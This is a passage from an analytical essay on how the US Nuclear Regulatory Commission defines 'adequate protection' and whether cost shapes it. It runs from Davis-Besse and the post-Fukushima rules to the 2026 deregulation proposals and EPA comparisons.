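Bell concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law let them act when they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Some officials had worried about defending the order in court. But FirstEnergy's president said he had told the director that the company would close the plant voluntarily if the NRC's engineers remained unconvinced, and the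 director confirmed this.

All five commissioners rejected the finding about cost. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the NRC considers an owner's burden only after it has secured adequate protection. He noted that the August request had allowed owners to justify a later date, that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the cracks found in the inspection were within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about at the time. But NIRS, an antinuclear group, wrote that the cracks and leaks found in the same inspection had vindicated the staff who wanted the order.

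The NRC's figures make the unanimous vote less reassuring than Meserve suggested. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the agency put the chance of an accident caused by a failed nozzle at about 1 in 50 a year. Over the 47 days from December 31 to February 16, that comes to roughly 1 in 400. An engineer could truthfully call that unlikely, but NRC regulations require an "extremely low" probability that this part of the cooling system will fail. The agency later wrote that Davis-Besse did not have to conform strictly to that requirement.

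Backup systems would probably have prevented a failed nozzle from damaging the core. The NRC multiplied the two chances:

0.02 nozzle accidents per year × 0.0027 chance of core damage = 0.000054 per year, or 5.4 in 100,000

GAO pointed out that the NRC generally refuses license changes that raise core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year or more. The NRC (2004) replied that the annual rate was an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a year without an inspection. It counted only the risk of core damage during the weeks of delay, which it put at about 5 in a million, although its own inputs give closer to 7 in a million.

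The NRC was right to count only the period of the delay, but this doesn't justify the decision. Under its guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits, an added core damage probability above 5 in 10 million is unacceptable, and even the lower estimate was ten times that. NRC officials replied that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants said the estimate left out corrosion and didn't account for uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

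GAO could not determine whether cost had driven the decision, because it found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute the agency's denial. The staff had kept no minutes of the meeting where they voted, and the NRC did not send FirstEnergy its safety reasoning until a year later. Bell had relied heavily on interviews, so the lack of evidence in the records doesn't contradict him. But it does show how easily the NRC can withdraw a finding about adequate protection without leaving a record.

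FirstEnergy shares the blame, because the NRC had relied on its assurances about the condition of the reactor lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a federal criminal case over false statements to the agency. The NRC also argued fairly that a December shutdown would have revealed the same cavity. Adequate protection does not always require immediate action, either, since the agency later gave owners until the end of 2016 to carry out its Fukushima orders.

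Even so, the director's position changed within two weeks, and the main new fact was FirstEnergy's offer. Some senior managers doubted that the earlier date and lower temperature improved safety much, and one official described the measures as "window dressing". Staff thought the dedicated operator would make a real difference, but FirstEnergy had planned to give that person other duties too. Bell's finding is therefore more convincing than the commissioners' denial. Cost seems to have made officials easier to persuade that the danger was small, though it probably didn't lead anyone to accept a danger they believed was serious.

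The episode also shows how the burden of proof can protect an owner. UCS observed that if the NRC needed irrefutable evidence of a leak before closing a plant, it could get that evidence only by closing the plant. Meserve denied that the NRC had demanded absolute proof. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, arguing that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should use their judgment in the rest.

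### The task force's first recommendation

Four months after the Fukushima accident, the NRC's task force proposed a broader way to clarify what adequate protection requires. It called the agency's treatment of severe accidents a "patchwork". Some protections were binding rules, while others were voluntary industry programs that inspectors did not routinely check. The task force's first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a systematic framework for adequate protection that would balance estimates of risk against defense in depth.

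The task force wanted a new category of requirements, treated as essential to adequate protection, for events more severe than plants were originally designed to withstand. The NRC would then have had to decide openly which severe-accident measures were needed for adequate protection, instead of waiting for each one to come up as a backfit.

The commissioners set the recommendation aside for separate study while the staff worked on the urgent orders. By December 2013 the staff had reduced it to three more modest proposals: a defined category for these severe events, a clearer policy on defense in depth, and limits on the credit the NRC gives for voluntary programs. In May 2014 the commissioners rejected the first two. They reaffirmed that voluntary programs should not replace requirements where adequate protection was in question, but did not say how to determine when it was in question.

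The NRC had reasonable grounds for caution, because the task force itself had concluded that American plants posed no imminent risk, and reclassifying decades of rules would have taken years. The commissioners' rejection of the recommendation is weak evidence of their motives, since the recommendation carried no cost that they could have been trying to avoid. But they chose to keep an unclear boundary after their own experts had identified it as a weakness.

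The practical effect appeared in 2015, when the staff proposed requiring the guidelines that plants keep for managing a melted core. Operators would use these after their emergency procedures had failed. The staff submitted a cost-benefit analysis, and the commissioners decided that a requirement was not justified. The guidelines remain voluntary, much as they were when the task force complained about the patchwork.

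### Filters and crowded fuel pools

In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended that the commissioners order filters for the vents on Mark I and Mark II containments. A filter traps much of the radioactive material that would otherwise escape through an open vent. Several European countries had required filters after the Chernobyl accident. The staff estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor.

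The staff put filters through the cost test rather than describing them as necessary for adequate protection. As with the 2013 vent order, they relied partly on qualitative considerations because the benefits they could express in dollars fell short of the costs. The commissioners put off a decision on filters in March 2013 and dropped the idea of a filter rule in August 2015. By then the staff had calculated that the risk of fatal cancer to people living near these plants was far below the NRC's health objective.

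That comparison omits much of what a filter is for, because the health objectives don't count lost land. People can leave before a radioactive cloud arrives, which keeps deaths low, but the cesium still contaminates their homes and farms. If the NRC considered prolonged evacuation a failure of adequate protection, the case for giving filters the label would have been much stronger. The decision is therefore evidence that the NRC sets a low standard for adequate protection, one based on deaths.

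The same question arose over used fuel. American plants store much of it in pools packed far more densely than their designers intended. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Moving older fuel into dry casks sooner would leave less radioactive material in the pool to escape.

In a 2013 study of a severe earthquake at one plant, the NRC staff estimated that a fire in a densely packed pool could force about 4 million people from their homes. They put the chance of a release from the pool at around 1 in 10 million a year or less. Even if every release were that large, the average would be small:

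4,000,000 people × 0.0000001 per year = 0.4 people displaced per year

A cost test built on such averages will rarely justify much spending. The staff concluded in November 2013 that faster transfer would bring only a minor safety benefit, and the commissioners closed the matter in May 2014. Chairman Allison Macfarlane dissented. She had co-written a 2003 study that urged owners to move most fuel into casks after five years.

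Edwin Lyman of UCS and the physicists Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel argued in *Science* in 2017 that the NRC had underestimated the benefit. The NRC's main analysis left out attacks on the pools and most damage more than 50 miles away. These are serious objections, but correcting the cost-benefit analysis would not by itself have moved crowded pools into the lower tier. The NRC would have had to decide that a very small chance of displacing millions of people was unacceptable at any price, and neither the Act nor the safety goals settles whether it is.

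In both cases cost openly influenced the outcome, which was lawful if the plants were already adequately safe. Critics who say the NRC let cost override safety are objecting to its earlier judgment that the plants met that standard. The agency explained at length why the improvements failed the cost test, but wrote much less about why the test applied to them.

### What the 2019 rule left out

In 2019 the NRC turned its 2012 orders on mitigation strategies and pool instruments into a permanent regulation. The staff's draft would have required more, and the dispute over what to leave out is the clearest example of commissioners disagreeing about what adequate protection includes.

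The mitigation order had required owners to protect their portable pumps and generators from extreme natural events, but it did not specify how high a flood or how strong an earthquake to protect against. On the day it issued the order, the NRC also asked owners to recalculate both hazards with current methods. The new calculations showed that about two-thirds of American plants faced hazards beyond what they were originally designed to handle, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*. These hazards included higher floods from heavy rain, failed dams and storm surge.

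In November 2014 the staff asked the commissioners to affirm that emergency strategies had to cope with the recalculated floods to ensure adequate protection. The commissioners replied in March 2015, and the staff took the reply as approval. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016) asked the commissioners to adopt a rule that included this requirement. Three months earlier, as Executive Director, he had granted Exelon's appeal over Byron and Braidwood.

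On January 24, 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove it. The vote followed party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Republicans Kristine Svinicki, the chairman, Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority, and Democrats Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) that the majority rejected large portions of the staff's rule. The rest became law as the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

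| Proposed requirement | Staff's 2016 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies that can cope with recalculated floods and earthquakes | Included | Removed; NRC reviews plants individually |
| Enough staff and working communications | Included | Removed; left to guidance |
| Drills, formal training methods and coordinated procedures for the new strategies | Included | Removed; left to guidance |
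| Radiation dose estimates for several damaged reactors at once | Already removed | Not included |

The majority argued in the revised backfitting assessment that the Commission had never made the affirmation the staff wanted in 2014. If the Commission had made it, it would have had to consider whether the public faced an imminent threat. Since nobody had done that analysis, the majority inferred that the Commission had not found the requirement necessary for adequate protection.

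This argument is weak. The lack of an analysis may show that the earlier commissioners made no finding, but not that the plants were safe enough without the requirement. The argument also makes the label harder to apply the next time, because officials who fail to ask whether a danger is imminent can later cite that omission as evidence that the plants were adequately protected.

The majority's engineering argument is better. Owners had calculated the new flood levels with the NRC's methods for new plants, which use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Older plants also have safety margins built into their original flood calculations. A new flood level above the old one therefore doesn't prove that a plant is unsafe. The majority thought that the NRC should examine such plants one at a time, and World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* reports that the agency said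 it would continue to do so.

Baran and Burns objected that the rule did not require owners to prepare for hazards calculated with up-to-date science. Their point is especially strong for emergency equipment, because portable pumps meant for events that exceed a plant's original design will be of little use if they are stored where a larger flood would reach them. Many owners had used their best estimates of the new flood levels, or added extra margin, when they chose where to keep the equipment. This reduced the immediate danger, but it also weakened the case for omitting the requirement, since many plants would have had less work to do to meet it.

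The NRC's draft rule attributed the cost mainly to owners' efforts to address the recalculated hazards. The majority removed this most expensive part, which is consistent with the theory that it wanted to save owners money. But its stated reasons concerned the backfit rule and the flood calculations. Commissioners who believed that the requirement went beyond adequate protection had to ask whether its benefits justified its cost. Two Democratic senators later pressed the agency to explain the omission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Dem Senators Want Answers NRC Post-Fukushima Safety Rule*. Without evidence of private discussions about expense, the vote shows mainly that three commissioners thought adequate protection required less than two others did.

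The NRC staff argued that adequate protection also required enough people and working communications, because owners could not carry out the mitigation strategies without them. The majority answered that the 2012 order had been sufficient without such requirements, because the accompanying guidance already covered staffing and communications. It added that turning the guidance into rules would not substantially increase safety.

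By that reasoning, a good voluntary practice can almost never become mandatory, because if every plant already follows the guidance, a rule adds no safety and fails the cost test. The NRC argued that flexible guidance lets owners develop better methods, and it had inspected most plants' arrangements. But an owner can depart from guidance more easily than from a regulation, and the inspections covered only what plants were doing at the time.

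The NRC dropped the dose-estimate requirement because it accepted the commenter's objection that it had not justified the requirement as necessary for adequate protection, and it had no cost-benefit case to support the requirement instead. The industry was already adding the ability to make these estimates voluntarily, so the decision probably saved owners little and is poor evidence that the NRC wanted to spare them expense. The backfit rule seems to have worked as intended.

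The majority was still willing to use the label for a minor change. The final rule requires some newer plants that are closing to keep certain emergency procedures until they have removed the fuel from the reactor, rather than only until they stop operating, a difference of perhaps days, weeks or months. The NRC found the change necessary for adequate protection because the original procedures had come from an order issued on that basis. The staff had similarly defended the flood requirement as an essential part of the 2012 order.

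### How strong an attack must guards resist?

The question of cost is more awkward for plant security. The NRC requires owners to defend their plants against a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant's private guards must be able to defeat. The agency treats this defense as part of adequate protection, so it can't lower the threat to save owners money. But it has also said the threat should be one that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to resist.

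After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC strengthened the threat that plants must defend against. GAO reviewed that work in 2006 and found the process generally logical and well defined. It also found that the staff had changed some recommendations after the industry objected to them, partly because of the cost of defending against certain weapons. GAO wrote that this made the NRC appear to have based changes on what the industry considered feasible rather than on what terrorists might do. It advised the agency to keep its threat assessors out of its discussions with owners and to develop criteria for what a private security force could reasonably handle.

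This is weaker evidence about motive than the evidence from Davis-Besse. A change that follows an industry complaint is not necessarily a concession on cost, because plant owners may know better than intelligence analysts whether a proposed defense would work. But when the complaint is about expense and the agency has no written criteria, an outsider can't tell whether the staff made the change for engineering reasons or because of the cost.

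In 2007 the NRC issued a regulation defining the attacks that plant owners must defend against. Congress had told it to consider attacks from the air, but the agency decided not to require guards to defend against them. It reasoned that the military and other federal agencies were responsible for stopping hostile aircraft, while owners had to be ready to limit the damage from fires and explosions. The advocacy group Public Citizen and others sued. They argued that the NRC had considered cost when it asked what a private security force could reasonably be expected to resist, although the Atomic Energy Act required it to base the decision on safety alone.

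The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). It did not accept that the guard-force standard was a disguised way to consider cost, and it upheld the agency's decision to leave air defense to the government. The ruling is consistent with a long-standing NRC regulation that excuses owners from defending their plants against enemies of the United States.

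Whether the standard excludes cost depends on why private guards can't meet a threat. They can't shoot down an airliner because the law doesn't let a power company own antiaircraft missiles, however much the owner spends. But if 20 guards would lose to a certain group of attackers and 40 would win, the limit is mostly money. Calling the larger force unreasonable would then make cost a factor in setting the minimum level of protection, which the D.C. Circuit forbade in 1987.

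The NRC could avoid the problem by first deciding what attack the public needs protection from, then dividing the defense between plant owners and the government. If private guards could handle only part of the attack, the agency would have to identify who would handle the rest. Starting from what guards can do makes it easier to leave a gap that nobody is responsible for. The details of the threat are secret, so people who live near a plant can't check whether such a gap exists.

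## Can the NRC lower what counts as adequate protection?

Since 2025, the NRC has been trying to remove or loosen a great many of its requirements. It may drop a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection because it costs too much, but it is not allowed to lower the adequate protection minimum to save money. The agency has never identified which of its rules make up that minimum, however, so it can usually describe a relaxation as a change to a requirement that goes beyond it.

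### What limits a relaxation

The backfit rule governs burdens that the NRC imposes on owners, so it is little help in deciding whether the agency can lower the standard. When the agency merely allows owners to do less, it does not have to apply the cost test, invoke an exception or prepare a documented evaluation.

The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum described a similar imbalance in enforcement in EFMR's 2013 critique, *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* He wrote that the NRC does a formal analysis before imposing a requirement, but usually does none before tolerating a plant's failure to meet one. At the time, 47 reactors were moving to new fire protection rules and were years from complying. When the power company Duke asked for two more years, the NRC did analyze the risk. It refused after finding that the delay would raise core damage frequency by four to 40 times the largest acceptable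 increase, depending on the plant's total risk.

The Atomic Energy Act sets one limit on relaxing requirements. Suppose the NRC lets new plants build a lower flood wall than its rules now require. It could explain that the old wall was higher than adequate protection required, in which case it may consider the money owners save. It could explain that better river data show smaller floods, so a lower wall gives the same protection. Or it could decide that the public should accept a flood risk the agency used to consider too high.

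Only the last explanation involves lowering the minimum standard. The NRC cannot use cost to justify that, because the reasoning of the 1987 decision applies to lowering the standard as well as raising it. The agency will therefore prefer one of the other explanations.

The other limit comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. To repeal or weaken a regulation, the NRC must normally publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. The Court held that an agency must explain repealing a rule more fully than not acting in the first place.

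*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. An agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. If the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings, the agency must explain the change more fully.

Critics are therefore in a stronger position to challenge a relaxation than a refusal to act. But they will struggle to prove that the NRC has gone below the minimum unless they can show what the minimum is.

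### What the NRC has finished

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its regulations. That deadline passed in November 2026 with the largest proposals still pending. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
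| Expiry date for the aircraft impact rule | Final since April 8, 2026; the rule lapses on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it |
| Use of Energy and War Department reactor data | Final rule announced October 22, 2026 |
| Narrower role for the NRC's safety advisory committee | Direct final rule announced November 12, 2026 |
| Security | Proposed; final rule planned for January 12, 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule planned for February 17, 2027 |
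| Licensing, siting and changes to certified designs | Proposed; final rule planned for February 26, 2027 |

The two autumn rules affect the evidence and advice behind a safety finding, but not the level of safety. Applicants may now use analyses and test data from federal demonstration reactors to support a license application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order.

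Beyond Nuclear and Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *13 Organizations* (2026) reports that thirteen groups attacked the proposal as a "Rubber-Stamp Rule" that violated the Atomic Energy Act. The final version clarifies that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. That wording addresses much of the objection, but a lot will still depend on how rigorously NRC engineers question another department's data.

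The November rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts whose advice Commissioner Ostendorff wanted before any redefinition of adequate protection. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recommended a similar focus to make licensing more efficient. If the NRC relaxed the standard in small steps, however, each step might look too routine for the committee to examine.

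### Retiring the aircraft rule

The expiry date for the aircraft rule comes from a different order, Executive Order 14270 of April 2025, which directed energy regulators to put expiry dates in their rules. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) explains that the 2009 rule required designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact if a large airliner hit the plant. When the NRC adopted the rule, it said the rule would improve safety and security but was not necessary for adequate protection.

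In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the NRC accepted that it could not lawfully put an expiry date on a regulation it needed to fulfill its statutory duty to protect the public. On the agency's own reading, then, the President's order did not apply to the minimum required for adequate protection. The NRC added that the vast majority of its regulations were needed for that duty, formed part of its licensing system or fell outside the order for another reason. An outsider could not tell from this statement which regulations made up that minimum.

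The NRC withdrew the aircraft provision after six of the 15 comment submissions raised significant objections, then reconsidered and reissued it in April 2026. The agency has promised to do a full cost-benefit analysis and take another round of comments before it decides whether to let the rule lapse.

One commenter feared that removing the rule would leave plants without adequate protection. The NRC replied in *The Sunset Rule* (2026) that it had not considered the rule necessary for adequate protection in 2009. It said it therefore did not have to show that removing the rule would maintain adequate protection, except where circumstances had arisen that it did not consider then.

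That exception deserved more attention. In 2009 the NRC was thinking mainly of large water-cooled reactors, whose strong containments already offer some protection against aircraft. Many developers now propose smaller or more advanced reactors, some without a similar containment, and the agency concedes that these may have less inherent protection. It cites this to argue that the rule would cost designers much more than it estimated in 2009, but the same fact weakens the 2009 judgment that plants would be safe enough without the rule.

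The NRC answers that the new designs are less likely to release radioactive material violently, rely more on passive safety and occupy less space. Other regulations still require applicants to assess aircraft hazards, and plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. These protections may well be enough, but that is a new question about adequate protection, which a finding about different reactors can't settle.

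The agency's revised view of cost is also incomplete. It notes that it has received several applications for certain licenses, though in 2009 it expected none for 20 years. More reactors increase the rule's total cost, but they also increase its total benefit, so the number of applicants alone does not make the rule less worthwhile.

The NRC also called the President's direction an "independent, and sufficient, justification" for adding the expiry date. That justification is easier to defend for a procedural step than for a repeal, and the agency stressed that the order did not tell it to repeal any particular rule. To let the rule lapse, the NRC will need reasons connected with the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the decision to the Commission.

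Nuclear News reports that future NRC regulations will carry expiry dates no more than five years away. The NRC says the order requiring these dates doesn't apply to rules needed for adequate protection, so any safety rules that expire should be improvements beyond that minimum. The NRC would then have to justify keeping such an improvement every few years, while the improvement could lapse without anyone justifying its removal.

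### Radiation doses below the limits

The NRC generally limits workers to 5 rem of radiation a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed operation. Even below those limits, owners must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a standard that lets them weigh cost. The July 2026 proposal would delete ALARA from the regulations.

Executive Order 14300 had directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model behind it, which assumes that any added dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer proportionately. According to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026), the agency kept the model because scientific evidence did not support declaring any dose categorically safe. In place of ALARA, owners would take more precautions as doses rose toward the limits. For doses to the public, they could ignore projected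 doses below 0.025 rem a year and use cost-benefit analysis above that.

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh argued that under the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard, designers could not tell how much shielding would count as reasonable. He called the standard a "moving target" in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), and said he expected little change at plants and hospitals with established programs. The NRC concluded that ALARA could add cost without a measurable safety benefit. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects meaningful savings for owners.

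The 1987 decision probably doesn't prevent the NRC from deleting the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC considers its dose limits sufficient for adequate protection, so reductions below them go beyond adequate protection.

The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written on behalf of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, calls the proposal "deeply flawed" and says the NRC should redo or abandon it. One difficulty is that the NRC has kept a model under which lower doses still bring a benefit. Suppose that a plant exposes 1,000 neighbors to 0.02 rem each a year:

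1,000 people × 0.02 rem × $5,200 per person-rem = $104,000 per year

A filter that halved the dose would be worth $52,000 a year. It would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost $30,000 a year, but the owner would not have to consider it because each neighbor's dose is below the 0.025 rem cutoff. The NRC can defend the cutoff as a way to avoid analyzing trivial doses, but it does not follow from the agency's own figures.

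Other parts of the proposal affect adequate protection more directly because they would change the dose limits themselves. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. The current rules already allow planned special exposures above 5 rem, but with more paperwork. Owners could also apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure, without the current cap of 0.5 rem a year.

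A limit that is sufficient for adequate protection may be stricter than necessary, so a higher limit is not automatically unlawful. But the NRC would have to find that people exposed to the higher dose were still adequately protected before it could raise the dose limit for the public. It could not consider the owner's savings on shielding in making that finding.

### Security without an upper tier to fall back on

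The NRC's June 2026 security proposal would replace many detailed instructions with performance standards, which set the result an owner must achieve but let the owner choose the method. The NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) says this would focus plants on credible risks and remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) lists changes to physical protection, cybersecurity, training and the storage of used fuel at separate sites. The NRC would also reduce the number of employees randomly tested for drugs.

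A performance standard can save money without reducing protection, for example if cameras let fewer guards do the same job. But for measures needed to defeat the design basis threat, the NRC would have to show that the new standard protects the public adequately. It cannot answer critics by saying that the old rule went beyond the minimum.

The NRC defends some of the drug-testing changes by saying they align its program with those of other federal agencies. Those agencies' experience is useful evidence about what works. But they may have considered cost when they chose their testing rates. If so, copying those rates without an independent safety judgment could allow cost to influence the NRC's own minimum.

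### Changes to certified designs

The NRC can certify a reactor design in advance, so that companies can build it at many sites without reopening the same questions. 10 CFR 52.63 lists seven grounds on which the agency may change a certified design. Executive Order 14300 called for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC could demand design changes during construction. In response, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to delete the ground that allows changes that increase standardization and to keep the other six.

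Adequate protection is one of the six grounds. The others are complying with the rules in force when the NRC certified the design, reducing unnecessary burden, supplying missing design details, correcting material errors, and making a substantial improvement that justifies its cost. The proposal would therefore still let the NRC require changes for adequate protection. A change made to reduce burden must also maintain protection, so the rules for certified designs already place an express limit on relaxations, while the backfit rule does not.

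The proposal would let owners depart from some approved design descriptions without the NRC's permission if the change met set criteria. Owners would gain more freedom from this than the NRC would lose. During construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, the owner needed nearly 200 license amendments, some for details with little bearing on safety. The NRC never refused an exemption solely because it would make the plant less standardized.

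The same part of the package would tighten one rule. The current criteria for changes to severe-accident equipment cover only accidents in which the danger lies outside the reactor vessel, so in the worst case an owner could permanently remove other important severe-accident features from service without asking the NRC first. The new criteria would cover all severe accidents.

### May the NRC count the benefits of nuclear power?

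The July siting proposal raises this question most directly. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas but would allow a reactor in a denser area if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. The agency has not yet written the guidance for these assessments.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that the current population criteria rest on decades-old assumptions about large reactors and exclude good sites, including some that already have nuclear plants. Commissioner Baran had objected to an earlier plan that would have allowed a new type of reactor in a town of 25,000 beside a large city. He thought this might be "insufficiently protective of public health and safety" for designs without operating experience (quoted in Common Dreams, 2022). Even if engineers are wrong about the reactor, distance from a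 city limits how many people an accident can harm.

Whether the comparison violates the cost-blind standard depends on how the NRC uses it. If everyone near the reactor would be adequately protected wherever it stood, the preference for remote sites adds protection beyond what is adequate, and the agency may weigh that addition against the benefits of a closer site. But if the danger to a dense population would otherwise make the site unacceptable, the NRC cannot use the value of the electricity to justify it. *Maine Yankee*, which the 1987 court followed, rejected that kind of reasoning. The NRC could avoid the problem by requiring applicants to show adequate protection before comparing benefits.

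The dispute extends beyond siting, because the NRC says it considered how nuclear power benefits economic and national security when it developed the whole July package. It cites section 3 of Executive Order 14300 and section 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing. Longstreth and colleagues explain that the Act made the agency update its mission statement to reflect nuclear energy's benefits to society.

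Supporters can argue that a regulator that considers only the risks of a reactor will overlook the harm from delaying or blocking it. Judge Williams made a similar point in 1987. The NRC also estimates that the package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million after discounting at 7 percent a year. Much of the saving comes from changes to licensing procedures, which the Atomic Energy Act does not bar the agency from making more efficient.

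Critics worry that the NRC will start promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. Its predecessor did both, which is why Congress created the NRC in 1974. Longstreth and colleagues recall that the predecessor's chairman promised to attend the groundbreaking for the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit before the safety review was complete. They favor reform but warn that overcorrecting could damage public confidence and slow new projects.

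The critics have the better legal argument about the minimum level of protection. The ADVANCE Act changed the NRC's mission statement but not section 182(a), and it required the NRC to remain consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. It says not to limit nuclear energy "unnecessarily", and a requirement needed for adequate protection is not unnecessary. An executive order cannot amend a statute. The NRC may consider the benefits of nuclear power when it decides on optional safety measures, sets procedures or chooses between two adequate designs, but not when it decides what level of protection is adequate.

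The NRC's general statement about benefits does not draw this distinction, and a court struck down the 1985 backfit rule over similar ambiguity. The agency could reduce the risk of another loss in court by stating in the final rule, if it is true, that benefits played no part in its findings on adequate protection.

The pace of the revision makes such findings harder to check. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), 11 states object that the public had 45 days to comment on the July package, compared with 120 days for Part 53. The NRC said it was "unable" to grant requests for more time. The states also oppose a narrower definition of construction, which would let companies build more of a plant before the NRC reviewed it. The agency says this would apply only to work that does not significantly affect a safety function. But the more a company has spent, the more pressure the NRC faces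 to approve the plant, although it may not lawfully consider that spending.

Some supporters of nuclear power share part of this concern. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wrote that guardrails must remain to achieve adequate protection, and Greenwald, the group's president, urged the NRC to check that the new rules work together. The aircraft rule shows why, because the NRC justified the rule's expiry partly by pointing to protections in Parts 53 and 100 of its regulations, and three months later it proposed to amend both parts.

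### What White House review adds

In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended White House review of significant regulations to independent agencies, including the NRC. Most other agencies had faced this review for decades. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, now examines the NRC's significant regulations before the agency issues them. The NRC's October 2026 rule on demonstration data, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, includes a section on this review. OIRA found that the aircraft rule's expiry date was not a significant action.

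Supporters of OIRA review say that an elected president should answer for what agencies do, and that outsiders can catch weak analysis. Critics can reply that OIRA's main tool is cost-benefit analysis, which the NRC may not use to set the minimum level of protection. Executive Order 12866, which underlies the review, applies only as far as the law permits, so OIRA cannot lawfully use cost as a reason to demand a lower minimum. But it can ask whether a costly requirement is needed for adequate protection, which would make it another party to the dispute over when that label applies.

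OIRA's review may leave a better record than private discussions within the NRC, because agencies must disclose the changes they make to a rule at OIRA's suggestion. Informal advice from OIRA before the NRC submits a draft is harder to trace. OIRA reviews regulations, not decisions about individual plants, so it would not normally review a finding that one plant is already safe enough.

Executive Order 14215 also binds executive branch employees to the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General. If the Attorney General concluded that "adequate" allowed the NRC to consider cost, the agency's lawyers could not ordinarily argue otherwise in court. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would still decide the question themselves, but only if someone likely to be harmed by the change brought a case.

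## Do other safety standards that exclude cost have the same disputes?

Other American regulators that must disregard cost have faced much the same arguments as the NRC over how much risk is too much. These arguments seem to arise with any minimum safety requirement that applies regardless of cost. The NRC's unexplained refusals to act stem more from its own procedures, since some of these other regulators must justify leaving a standard unchanged.

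| Standard | Legal test | Where cost may count |
|---|---|---|
| National air quality limits | "Requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety | In carrying out the limit, but not in setting it |
| Toxic emissions such as vinyl chloride (1987 ruling) | A "safe" level, then an ample margin of safety | In choosing the margin |
| Workplace chemicals such as benzene | A significant risk, then the lowest feasible exposure | In judging what an industry can afford |
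| Cancer-causing additives | None allowed | Nowhere |

### Air pollution with no known safe level

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), businesses and three states argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that EPA could consider cost when deciding what limits were "requisite" to protect health. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", so it would have granted such an important power clearly.

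The challengers also made an argument like Judge Williams's in the 1987 NRC case. They said a very strict limit might close whole industries, and the resulting poverty might harm more people than the cleaner air helped. Scalia accepted that this could happen but replied that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, by letting EPA waive deadlines for essential facilities and letting states consider cost when deciding which polluters had to make cuts. Justice Stephen Breyer added that EPA could weigh one health risk against another. For example, ground-level ozone may block some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so EPA could count that benefit when limiting ozone.

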